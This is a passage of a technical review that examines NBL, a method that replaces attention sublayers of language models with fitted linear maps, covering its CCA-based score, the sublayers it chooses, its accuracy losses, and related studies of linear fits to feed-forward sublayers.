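From the smallest model to the largest, $d$ grows fourfold and the time per layer grows about fourteenfold, close to the sixteenfold increase that the $d^2$ term implies. These times do not include running text through the models, because the inputs were random matrices. A full run on an 8B model took less than 30 minutes on a single A100, which is very little compute by the standards of large language models. A user who wants a different $m$ can reuse the same scores.

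### The theorem and its proof

The theoretical case for the score is a theorem about the normalized error of the best linear predictor. Let the input have $h_{\text{in}}$ components and the output $h_{\text{out}}$, and let $r$ be the smaller of the two numbers. Then

$$\mathrm{NMSE} \;\le\; (h_{\text{out}} - r) + \sum_{i=1}^{r} (1-\rho_i^2).$$

The term in brackets is positive only when the output has more components than the input. Some output directions then have no canonical correlation, and each of these adds 1 to the bound. An attention sublayer returns as many components as it receives, so the term is zero and the bound equals the CCA score. For a layer that expanded 4,096 components to 16,384, the bound would be at least 12,288, however well a matrix fitted the layer.

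Erdogan and colleagues state the theorem for self-attention layers, but the proof uses nothing specific to attention. It holds for any two sets of variables whose covariance matrices have inverses. For a sublayer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the proof starts from the trace of the error covariance and uses the singular value decomposition of $M$ to rewrite it as the exact weighted formula, in which $w_i$ is the share of the output variance along the $i$-th whitened output direction. Every line up to there is an equation. Only the last step introduces an inequality. No share can exceed 1, so setting every weight to 1 can only increase the sum:

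$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,(1-\rho_i^2) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} (1-\rho_i^2).$$

The true weights sum to 1, and the ones that replace them sum to $d$.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose a sublayer has $d = 4096$ and all its canonical correlations equal 0.99. Each term $1-\rho_i^2$ is then 0.0199. A weighted average of equal numbers is that same number, whatever the weights, so the normalized error is 0.02. The bound is

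$$4096 \times 0.0199 \approx 81.5 .$$

The normalized error can never exceed 1, the error from always guessing the average output, so a bound of 81.5 is true but uninformative. The bound falls below 1 only if the average of the $1-\rho_i^2$ is less than $1/4096$, which for equal correlations means at least 0.99988 each. If a single correlation is zero, the bound is 1 even when the other 4,095 are perfect.

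The same correlations provide a better bound. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so

$$\mathrm{NMSE} \le 1 - \rho_d^2 ,$$

where $\rho_d$ is the smallest canonical correlation. In the example this gives 0.02, the exact answer. It is never above 1 and never worse than the theorem's bound, whose sum contains the same term along with others that cannot be negative. As a ranking, however, it would be poor, because one unpredictable direction with hardly any variance could put a sublayer at the bottom.

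Erdogan and colleagues write that a bound is essential for making sure the approximation is acceptable. The theorem cannot ensure this at the widths of current language models, but step 5 of the procedure does not rely on such a guarantee, since it only compares the scores with one another. All attention sublayers in a model have the same $d$, so dividing every score by $d$ leaves the order unchanged. NBL thus ranks sublayers by their average squared canonical correlation, one of the measures that Kornblith and colleagues tested in 2019.

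How well this average tracks the actual error depends on where the output's variance lies. Rearranging the exact formula separates the two:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(1-\rho_i^2) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{d}\Big)(1-\rho_i^2).$$

The second sum is zero if all directions carry equal variance or if all correlations are equal. It is negative if the high-variance directions are also the most predictable, and positive if they are the least predictable.

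In trained networks, variance is usually spread very unevenly across directions. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) used the average canonical correlation to test whether two networks had learned the same thing up to a linear map. The paper calls it well known that most of the variability lies in a low-dimensional subspace, with many noisy dimensions left over. An unweighted score mostly reflects those noisy dimensions because there are so many of them. For example, in each of two hypothetical sublayers with $d = 4096$, 96 directions carry 95% of the output variance and the other 4,000 share the rest.

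| | Correlations in the 96 strong directions | Correlations in the 4,000 weak directions | CCA score | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer P | 0.99 | 0.30 | 3,642 | 0.06 |
| Sublayer Q | 0.30 | 0.99 | 167 | 0.87 |

NBL would replace Q long before P, even though a matrix reproduces 94% of P's output variance and only 13% of Q's. Real sublayers may be less extreme. The two rankings will mostly agree if strong and weak directions tend to be predictable together, but the theorem does not guarantee this agreement.

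The exact error can be computed from the same covariance matrices as the score, without whitening the output or decomposing $M$. Ranking by the exact error would require computing $W$ for every sublayer instead of only the $m$ that NBL replaces.

There is still an argument for ignoring variance. Morcos and colleagues considered invariance especially suitable for neural networks because a layer's output typically goes through another affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) before the network uses it. In a finished model, though, that map is fixed, and it amplifies errors in some directions and shrinks them in others by amounts that neither variance shares nor equal weights reflect. NBL uses equal weights because they give a convenient upper limit in a proof, and the proof gives no reason to think they reflect how much each direction matters to later layers.

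### One output for the score, another for the matrix

The main description of NBL uses the same output, $y = f(x)$, to compute the correlations and to fit the matrix. The more detailed algorithm in the appendix computes the correlations between the input and the residual output, $x + f(x)$, but still fits the matrix to $f(x)$.

Using the residual output changes the score a lot, because the residual output contains a copy of the input. The fitted function stays the same, since a fit to the residual output would give $I + W$ in place of $W$.

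In the two-variable example, where the inputs have variances 100 and 1, suppose the output $(x_1 + e_1,\; x_2 + e_2)$ is a residual output. The update is then $(e_1, e_2)$, which is uncorrelated with the input. A linear map predicts 98% of the variance of the residual output but none of the update's variance, so the fitted matrix $W$ is zero. The bias is the average update, which is also zero here. Replacing this sublayer with the fitted linear map is therefore the same as deleting it, even though it has canonical correlations of 0.995 and 0.707 and a CCA score of 0.51.

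When the score is computed from the residual output, the theorem bounds the normalized error of that output, which is 0.019 here. The normalized error of the update is 1, almost twice the score, so the score is not a bound on it.

For any update that is uncorrelated with the input, the correlations follow from the sizes alone. Let $C_{FF}$ be the covariance matrix of the update and let $\nu_i$ be the eigenvalues of $C_{XX}^{-1} C_{FF}$. Each $\nu_i$ is the ratio of the update's variance to the input's variance along one direction, and

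$$1 - \rho_i^2 = \frac{\nu_i}{1+\nu_i}.$$

If no matrix can predict any of the update from the input, but the update's variance is 1% of the input's in every direction, all canonical correlations are still 0.995. With $d = 4096$, the score is about 41, half that of the sublayer whose correlations were all 0.99.

This is also how the score differs from the cosine similarity that He and colleagues used in LLM-Drop. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it always rates a short update as unimportant. The CCA score compares variances direction by direction. In the two-variable example, the update adds only 2 to a total variance of 101, but along $x_2$ it is as large as the input, and that one direction contributes 0.50 of the score of 0.51. A sublayer that writes small amounts into parts of the residual stream where little else varies will therefore rank as negligible under LLM-Drop but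 important under NBL.

A large update also gets a good score if it is linear. Suppose a sublayer adds a copy of the input rotated by ninety degrees, so that the update is $(-x_2, x_1)$. The update is as long as the input, and both canonical correlations are exactly 1. Replacing the sublayer with a matrix would reproduce the update exactly, while deleting it would lose half the variance of the residual output.

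Computing correlations on the residual output can also hide a linear update. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a sublayer can cancel what is in the stream by adding its negative. Suppose the update is $-x + e$, with the same $e_1$ and $e_2$ as before. A matrix predicts 98% of this update, but the input cancels out of the residual output, leaving only $e$, which is uncorrelated with the input. The table compares the three sublayers, with squared errors in the same units as the variances.

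| Update | $R^2$ of the update | Score from the update | Score from the residual output | Fitted matrix | Squared error after deletion | Squared error after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ (small, unpredictable) | 0 | 2 | 0.51 | $0$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x$ rotated by ninety degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | the rotation | 101 | 0 |
| $-x + e$ (cancels the input) | 0.98 | 0.51 | 2 | $-I$ | 103 | 2 |

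The sublayers in the first and last rows swap scores when the output changes, yet replacing either one causes the same squared error. That error may not be equally harmful in both cases, because in the first row it disturbs a stream that still has a total variance of 103, while in the last row it is everything that was left in the stream.

Scoring the residual output is reasonable for compression. Later sublayers receive $x + f(x)$, so error should be measured relative to that sum, and replacing a sublayer can speed up the model whether its update is small or linear. But a low score doesn't show that a sublayer is linear. It can mean that a matrix reproduces the update, that the update is small relative to the residual stream, or some mixture of both, and only the first gives NBL an advantage over deleting the sublayer. Computing the $R^2$ of the update as well would distinguish these cases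 with almost no extra computation.

### What predictability means for attention

If the input and the update itself are highly correlated, the input at a position is enough to predict what attention adds there, on average over the calibration text. Several quite different attention patterns lead to this.

The simplest case is a head that attends only to the current token. A head takes a weighted average of the value vectors $W_V x_j$, so if the current token gets all the weight, the average is that token's own value vector. Apart from the normalization at the input, the head then applies a fixed matrix to $x_i$. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) calls this state value-non-mixing. The first token of any text is always in this state because it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

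A head can be in the same state without focusing on itself if all the value vectors it averages are identical. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* produces this state using a text of one repeated token, without the usual marker at the start, to test whether the state leads to attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention from all the others. Putting a different token at the first, second or third position controls where the state begins and ends. Repeated tokens are unlike natural language, but they isolate the condition under which the attention weights don't affect the head's output.

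Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, measured how close ordinary text comes to this, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Over 1,024 training sequences of 2,048 tokens, Zhai averaged three quantities in each layer: the cosine similarity between value vectors in the same head and sequence, the attention weight on the current position, and the cosine similarity between a head's output and the token's own value vector. Value vectors tended to point in similar directions, and the current position got a relatively high weight. As a result, the heads' outputs resembled the token's own value vector, and the resemblance increased in deeper layers.

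This gives a mechanism for linear redundancy in deep attention sublayers, but high cosine similarity does not guarantee high canonical correlation. If all value vectors share a large constant component, they will have high cosine similarities, and so will the outputs, but CCA subtracts the averages first, so the constant contributes nothing to the correlation. In a replaced sublayer, the bias $b$ would supply this constant. Cosine similarity also ignores length. An output could always point along the token's own value vector while its length depended on the other tokens, and no matrix applied to $x_i$ could predict that length.

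Zhai considered the resemblance a waste of attention's capacity, since the residual path already carries the token's own information to the feed-forward sublayer. The proposed remedy subtracts from each head's output $y_i$ its projection onto the token's own value vector $v_i$:

$$z_i = y_i - \frac{y_i^\top v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\, v_i .$$

Zhai trained models with and without this step and compared their average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

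| Parameters | Standard attention | With the projection removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 58.1 | 59.4 |

The advantage in training and validation loss also grew with sequence length, which ranged from 512 to 16,384 tokens. In models trained this way, attention evidently does not have to carry the component along the token's own value vector. NBL does the opposite by keeping what a matrix can compute from the token's own vector and discarding the rest of what attention gathers. Zhai's results make it plausible that much of a standard attention update concerns the current token, but they also suggest that the rest is more valuable.

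A linear map may also fit a head well even if the head always attends to other tokens. If the head always attends to a first token that is the same in every text, it adds the same vector everywhere, and the bias reproduces that vector. If the head gathers information about the text's topic, earlier sublayers may already have added that information to the current vector, and a matrix can then recover it. In both cases the attention weights on distant positions would be large, even though on that text the update depended on those positions little, if at all, beyond what the current vector already contained.

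The averages behind the score can hide a head that depends on context. In Mistral-7B, each attention sublayer has 32 heads, and each head writes into a subspace of at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. Suppose 31 heads are exactly linear in $x_i$ and the last one copies information from earlier text that the current vector does not contain. All output directions outside that head's subspace remain perfectly predictable, so at least 3,968 canonical correlations equal 1 and the CCA score is at most 128, about 3% of its maximum. This holds even if the copying head produces half of the variance in the update, when the normalized error could be 0.5. The exact error would reveal such a head if its updates are large.

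Neither measure can show whether the error is spread evenly over the tokens. Suppose a sublayer is exactly linear at 99% of tokens, but at the other 1%, scattered at random, its update has the same average size and is unrelated to the current vector, such as a name from several pages earlier. Every canonical correlation is then 0.99, the score with $d = 4096$ is 81.5 and the normalized error is 0.02. A sublayer with a slight error at every token can have the same values. The best matrix is 0.99 times the true linear map. Its squared error is 0.01% of the update's variance at ordinary tokens and 198% at the rare ones, about twice the error from deleting the sublayer.

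## Which layers were chosen and what the models lost (2025)

Erdogan and colleagues tested NBL on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which have 32 attention sublayers each, and on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. The DeepSeek model is Llama-3.1-8B further trained on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran the 70B model in quantized form, with lower-precision weights that take up less memory.

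### The later half comes first

The paper's appendix lists the order in which NBL would replace the sublayers of each model. The table shows the start and end of each list, with C4 as the calibration text and the sublayers numbered from zero.

| Model | First eight | Last four |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25, 26, 27, 24, 23, 22, 28, 30 | 3, 0, 2, 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25, 26, 29, 28, 27, 24, 31, 23 | 2, 3, 0, 1 |
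| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25, 26, 29, 27, 24, 20, 23, 28 | 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, quantized | 62, 65, 59, 66, 63, 61, 46, 58 | 17, 0, 2, 1 |

The lists in the appendix start with the sublayers NBL replaces first, as the text beside them makes clear. They therefore run from least to most important, although a heading wrongly describes the order as most to least.

In the three smaller models, the first 16 entries are exactly sublayers 16 to 31, and in the 70B model the first 40 are sublayers 40 to 79. To replace half of the attention sublayers, one could therefore skip the calculation and take the later half. With 12 replacements in Mistral-7B, the score again selects the last 12 sublayers. In Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model, it selects the last 12 except that it includes sublayer 19 instead of 30.

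Whole blocks follow the same trend. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that the $R^2$ of a linear fit to each block of Mistral-7B rises steadily with depth, from 0.17 to 0.93.

Replacing the entire later half leaves no attention after block 15, so the model processes each token separately from there. The current token's vector must already contain whatever a prediction needs from earlier text, a constraint that the scores do not show. Yom Din and colleagues had created the same situation in GPT-2.

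If no attention remains in the later half of the model, the blocks there don't use the vectors of earlier prompt tokens. A program could then predict the next token by running only the last prompt token through those blocks. This would add to the compute saved within the sublayers themselves.

### Accuracy, memory and speed

The next table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks and the size of the key-value store for 64 texts of 4,096 tokens. The store is the same size for both models.

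| Attention sublayers replaced | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Key-value store | Limit on speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 24 GB | 1.33× |
| 12 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 20 GB | 1.60× |
| 16 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 16 GB | 2.00× |

Mistral-7B averaged 70.1 with four replacements, so the next four barely lowered its average. Going from 12 to 16 replacements lowered the average by 9.5 points in Mistral-7B and 6.6 in Llama-3.1-8B.

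The intact models need 32 GB for the same texts. At 128,000 tokens per text, the store would grow to 1,000 GB, and replacing 16 sublayers would cut it to 500 GB.

The last column follows from the way the cost of reading a prompt grows with its length $n$. Erdogan and colleagues write the cost as

$$O\big((K-m)\,n^2 d + m\,n d\big)$$

for $m$ replacements among $K$ sublayers. The second term should be $m\,n d^2$, since multiplying a vector by a $d \times d$ matrix takes $d^2$ multiplications, but this does not affect the limit. For very long prompts the $n^2$ term outweighs everything else, including the feed-forward sublayers, and the speedup approaches $K/(K-m)$. At short lengths there is much less to gain.

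In the best-known result, the DeepSeek model ran 32% faster with 12 sublayers replaced. The abstract, including the version in the conference proceedings, reports an accuracy loss of less than 1%, but the paper's own table shows a loss of 1.2 points. That is more than 1.2% of the original accuracy, because the average was below 100. The loss is still small for that much speed.

Replacing an attention sublayer with a matrix is worthwhile only when it preserves accuracy that deleting the sublayer would lose. Deletion saves the same key-value memory and is at least as fast, since it leaves no matrix to multiply by. When He and colleagues deleted eight attention sublayers from Mistral-7B, its average score fell by only half a point, so replacement had hardly any lost accuracy to recover.

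### Where the accuracy went

Llama-3.1-8B's losses were very uneven, which the average does not show. The last column of the table comes from *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025), which removed all attention from the same model and tested it on six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 12 replaced | 16 replaced | Change | No attention at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
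| ARC-Easy (school science) | 79.1 | 71.8 | −7.3 | 26.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.2 | 46.8 | −5.4 | 25.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 82.3 | 81.6 | −0.7 | – |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | 26.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.8 | 39.1 | −25.7 | 23.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 45.2 | 41.8 | −3.4 | – |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 79.9 | 77.0 | −2.9 | 53.6 |
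| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 74.0 | 73.1 | −0.9 | 49.1 |

The intact model scored 65.1 on MMLU. Replacing twelve sublayers lowered the score by 0.3 points, and replacing four more (16, 17, 18 and 30) lowered it by another 25.7. That second drop was almost half of the total loss across the eight benchmarks from twelve replacements to sixteen. BoolQ barely changed, but its range is narrower than it looks because always answering yes would score about 62%.

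The scores in the final column are close to chance, so the model needs at least some attention to do well on these benchmarks. With 16 replacements, it kept about 38% of its original margin over chance on MMLU.

One possible reason is the format of the test. The researchers put five worked examples before each MMLU question, and in the usual version of the test the model answers with the letter of the right option. To do so, it must match the content of an option to its letter and carry the result to the last token. If part of that happens in blocks 16 to 18, replacing their attention would disrupt it, while scores would fall less on tasks scored on the text of an answer. The experiments do not test this explanation.

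Deletion caused almost the same collapse in Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the model. It scored 38.2 on MMLU after He and colleagues removed 16 attention sublayers. The models differ slightly, and the chosen sublayers may differ too, but the similar results suggest that the matrices recovered little of what the model needed for MMLU. That would make sense if the missing part was information from other tokens.

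### Text from another source

Replacing a layer with a fitted matrix can also work less well than deleting it. Erdogan and colleagues calibrated on C4 or on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then measured perplexity on both. When the calibration and test text came from different collections, replacement gave a higher perplexity than deletion in all four cases. In one case, replacement gave a perplexity of 9.57, 28% higher than the 7.48 for deletion.

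The least-squares fit guarantees that the matrix and bias have no more squared error than deletion, because deletion is the same as setting both to zero. This guarantee holds only on the calibration text, and only for one sublayer at a time with its original input. The formula for the matrix contains $C_{XX}^{-1}$, which can assign large weights to directions in which the calibration inputs hardly varied. If another kind of text varies more in those directions, the matrix adds a large error to the residual stream. Deletion doesn't have this risk because it uses the calibration text only to choose the sublayers.

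The choice of sublayers is much less sensitive to the text. For both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, NBL selects the same sets of 12 and 16 sublayers with C4 as with WikiText-2, and the sets of the first eight share seven. The harm therefore most likely comes from the fitted matrices.

In their discussion of limitations, Erdogan and colleagues describe NBL as stable across calibration sets. This is fair for the rankings, but the perplexities are evidence against it for the compressed model. The perplexities also matter in practice, because a deployed model will process code, dialogue and other text that may differ from C4 more than Wikipedia does.

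### Does canonical correlation choose better than cosine distance?

NBL chooses sublayers and fits matrices in separate steps, so one can keep its matrices but choose the sublayers by cosine distance, the criterion LLM-Drop uses. Erdogan and colleagues compared the two criteria and favoured canonical correlation. To show how often the criteria disagree, the table uses their published rankings to count the sublayers that both would choose.

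| Model and calibration text | First 4 | First 8 | First 12 | First 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, C4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiText-2 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, C4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WikiText-2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, C4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, quantized, C4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

For Mistral-7B calibrated on C4, the criteria select the same sublayers at all four sizes, so the choice of criterion cannot explain any difference in performance between those compressed models.

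In Llama-3.1-8B, cosine distance and canonical correlation differ most on the first four sublayers to replace, with only sublayer 25 on both lists. The model loses almost nothing even with eight sublayers replaced, so it is a poor test of which four are best. The two sets are nearly the same by the time accuracy starts to fall. With 16 replacements, they are sublayers 15 to 30 for cosine distance and 16 to 31 for canonical correlation.

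For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives these averages.

| Sublayers replaced | Chosen by cosine distance | Chosen by canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| 12 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| 16 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

The first two differences are too small to interpret. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so its score has a standard error of about two points, which by itself gives the average a standard error of nearly 0.3 points.

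The claim that canonical correlation chooses better therefore depends on the last row, which contains an error. In that row, the cosine table lists the same individual benchmark scores as the canonical correlation table. Those scores average 62.5, but the average printed next to them is 58.0. Perhaps 58.0 is correct and someone copied the wrong scores into the row. In that case, replacing sublayer 15 instead of 31 would have lowered the average by 4.5 points. That is possible, given how much damage replacing sublayers 16, 17, 18 and 30 together did, but it can't be confirmed without the correct scores.

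Some of the rankings may contain similar mistakes. The cosine and canonical lists agree in all 32 places for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in the last 16 for Mistral-7B on C4. Two different scores are unlikely to produce such long identical sequences, especially since the lists for Mistral-7B on WikiText-2 differ throughout. One of the cosine lists for Llama-3.1-8B also omits sublayer 10. Even so, the WikiText-2 lists for Mistral-7B lead to the same conclusion, since they share 11 of the first 12 sublayers and all of the first 16. An independent replication would help, but none appears to have been published.

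The lists differ consistently on the last attention sublayer, which canonical correlation tends to rank higher than cosine distance does. On C4, canonical correlation ranks it 7th in Llama-3.1-8B, while cosine distance ranks it 17th. The ranks are 12th and 17th in the DeepSeek model, and 23rd and 35th in the 70B model. This pattern would arise if the last sublayer changed the direction of the vectors considerably, but in a way that a matrix or a constant could mostly reproduce. Such a sublayer would be a good candidate for replacement but not for deletion. The paper does not report the result of replacing only the last sublayer.

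The two criteria lead to such similar choices of layers that criticism of one largely applies to the other. Hinostroza and colleagues found that cosine similarity often correlates only weakly or moderately with the accuracy a model loses when a layer is removed. The agreement also doesn't establish whether the later sublayers score well under canonical correlation because their updates are linear or only because those updates are small.

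### Recomputing the scores

NBL scores the sublayers only once. On Mistral-7B, Erdogan and colleagues tested a greedy refinement that replaces a few sublayers, runs the calibration text through the changed model, and computes new scores before choosing more.

| Sublayers replaced | Scores computed once | Scores recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
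| 16 | 58.8 | 57.7 |

The benchmark scores for the last entry average 56.9, so the printed 57.7 is probably another error. The greedy version was worse at every number of replacements, and clearly worse at 12. MMLU fell from 62.2 with eight replacements to 46.3 with 12 and 34.3 with 16, while BoolQ fell less, from 82.7 to 81.0 and then 76.1.

The researchers explain that each replacement changes the activations and makes the ranking inconsistent. But replacements in the one-pass version change the activations too, and that version does not measure the change. The greedy scores describe the inputs that the sublayers actually receive, so they should be more accurate. If more accurate scores lead to worse choices, a low score is an unreliable sign that replacing a sublayer will do little harm. The researchers also noticed that the greedy procedure chose earlier sublayers, which are usually harder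 to replace. The one-pass ranking may work well mainly because it follows depth so closely.

A matrix that replaces a whole block must also approximate the block's feed-forward sublayer. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaced a group of blocks with a linear map estimated from a small calibration set, also without training, and reports high performance at low compression ratios. Errors can build up quickly as more blocks are replaced. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, replacing five blocks one after another lowered the $R^2$ of the linear fit from 0.94 to 0.60 and raised perplexity by 151.

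Training can repair some of the damage, but how much depends on the model. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* replaced all standard attention with linear attention, which needs less computation and still moves information between tokens. It then fine-tuned the new parts with LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weight matrices. After two passes through the training data, the average on six benchmarks had risen from 46.9 to 50.8 in Mistral-7B and from 34.8 to 39.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The intact models scored 68.3 and 73.0. Replacing all standard attention is a far more drastic change than replacing 12 sublayers, so these results are weak evidence of how well tuning would repair an NBL model.

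### Long texts

Erdogan and colleagues recommend NBL particularly for long contexts, where it saves the most time and memory. Their accuracy benchmarks mostly use short questions, and they did not test whether a compressed model can still find a fact in a long document.

NBL's choice of layers may make it harder for a model to find information in long documents. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) measured how well the attention sublayers of several language models pick out the relevant passages of a long document. Only some did so accurately, and most of those were in the second half of the network, the half that NBL replaces first. The study also used multi-part questions in which the later parts depended on the answer to the first. Earlier sublayers concentrated on the passage for the first part, and later ones gave more weight to the passages for the dependent parts.

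A sublayer may attend strongly to a passage even if the model doesn't need that sublayer to answer. Earlier sublayers might have gathered enough information, as they evidently had for BoolQ, where the answer is in a short text just before the question. But a model with 16 replacements has no attention after block 15, so its later blocks could not use a first answer to look up a second passage. C4 calibration text might not reveal this loss, because the CCA score can be low even when errors at a few tokens are large.

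## Whether a good linear fit means a layer can be replaced (2026)

Erdogan and colleagues replaced at least four attention sublayers at a time, so their results do not show how well the fit of one sublayer predicts the damage from replacing it. Two studies from 2026 replaced single feed-forward sublayers and measured perplexity after each replacement. The matrix fitted to a feed-forward sublayer receives the same information as the sublayer, so a poor fit is a sign of nonlinearity.

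### Linear fits for 36 feed-forward sublayers

Whipp studied three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, each with 12 blocks and a $d$ of 768. For every feed-forward sublayer, Whipp recorded about 15,000 inputs and updates on Wikipedia text, solved exactly for the best linear map, and computed $R^2$ on held-out tokens. The target was the update, so the residual path could not inflate the scores.

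| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The rankings of attention sublayers in NBL followed depth closely, but these profiles have no common pattern. Even GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which use the same nonlinear function, GELU, differ in which sublayers are linear. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural. The comparison rules out the nonlinear function as the explanation, but the two models also differ in other parts of their design. For example, Pythia computes attention and the feed-forward update in parallel, while GPT-2 computes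 them in sequence.

A low $R^2$ from a trained linear layer may reflect unfinished training. When Whipp trained a linear layer on GPT-2's block 1 by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, the layer reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25, while the exact solution gives 0.95. Training would have needed about 50,000 steps because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

### One direction can carry the whole fit

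GPT-2's block 2 has the highest score in the table, but the median $R^2$ of its 768 output components is only 0.16. To explain this, Whipp counted how many directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full $R^2$. The method is reduced-rank regression, which is the same calculation as the redundancy analysis of the 1970s. This sublayer needs only one direction. If a matrix predicts that direction perfectly and the rest of the output with an $R^2$ of 0.16, the direction must hold about 99.5% of the output variance.

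| Feed-forward sublayer | $R^2$ | Median $R^2$ of the components | Directions needed | Added perplexity when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 | – |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

The first row gives no performance drop because Whipp's text gives 0.77 points for block 2, while the detailed results list that figure for block 1.

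A linear fit to block 2 has an $R^2$ of 0.996 but misses 84% of the variance in the median component, so most of the block's output is not a linear function of its input. Pythia's block 0 has a lower $R^2$, but a linear fit captures much more of the variance in its median component. The median is therefore more informative than the overall $R^2$ for interpretability.

In the table, however, replacing GPT-2's block 1 does little damage even though most of its components fit badly, presumably because later blocks depend on its one dominant direction. CCA gives every whitened direction equal weight, so it would probably rate this sublayer as a poor candidate for compression. Whipp did not compute canonical correlations, and the output components are not the canonical directions, so this rating is only likely.

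### A good fit can still be expensive

Replacing llama-160m's block 0 with a matrix that explained 96% of the variance raised perplexity by 76 points, from a baseline of about 41. Replacing block 3 raised it by 40 points, although the matrix explained 98% of the variance. In GPT-2, replacing block 10 raised perplexity by 5.5 points, although the matrix explained only 67%.

A dominant direction cannot explain the damage in llama-160m's block 0, because the fit there is spread over 193 directions and the median component scores 0.68. Whipp added to the matrix a small bilinear term, which multiplies pairs of weighted sums of the inputs. The term raised $R^2$ by only 0.002, or 0.2% of the output's variance, but replacing the block then increased perplexity by 43 points instead of 76.

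Replacement can also do relatively little harm when the linear fit is poor. In two feed-forward sublayers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best matrix explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, and replacement added 2.9 to 5.1 points to a perplexity of 19.8. Whipp treats this test as only a rough indication. Deleting the same sublayers would be a natural comparison. If deletion raises perplexity by about as much, the model hardly needs their updates, and the quality of the fit doesn't matter.

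The blocks in the table that do a lot of harm when replaced are all early ones. In *CascadeFormer*, Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) attribute the importance of early layers to training. In a residual network, the training signal that reaches a layer is the sum of a direct contribution from the output and one from each later layer, so early layers receive signals from more sources. In a 16-layer model that they trained, removing layers with a larger accumulated signal tended to do more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.62. They also made an 8-layer model run its last four layers several times with the same weights, which gave those layers more later computations to learn from, and the four layers became more important. However, this may be simply because removing a layer that runs two to five times takes away more computation. There are also exceptions to the pattern, such as GPT-2's block 0, which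 can be replaced with little harm.

### A few tokens can account for most of the cost

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh replaced single feed-forward sublayers in six models ranging from 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the smallest and largest rise in perplexity from replacing a sublayer in each model.

| Model | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% (block 8) | 12.3% (block 23) |
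| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% (block 5) | 3.7% (block 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% (block 5) | 117.9% (block 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% (block 12) | 28.6% (block 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% (block 6) | 31.7% (block 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% (block 10) | 513.2% (block 0) |

The GPT-2 Medium row leaves out block 0, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. Balogh tested only some blocks in three of the Pythia models.

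Both studies include Pythia-160M, and their results are similar for block 2, where replacement adds 56 points in Whipp's test and about 53 in Balogh's. For block 0, Whipp measured an increase of 52 points, while Balogh measured 16.9%, or fewer than 8 points. The studies fitted their matrices on different samples, and Balogh used a ridge term, so how much a replacement adds may depend heavily on how one fits the matrix.

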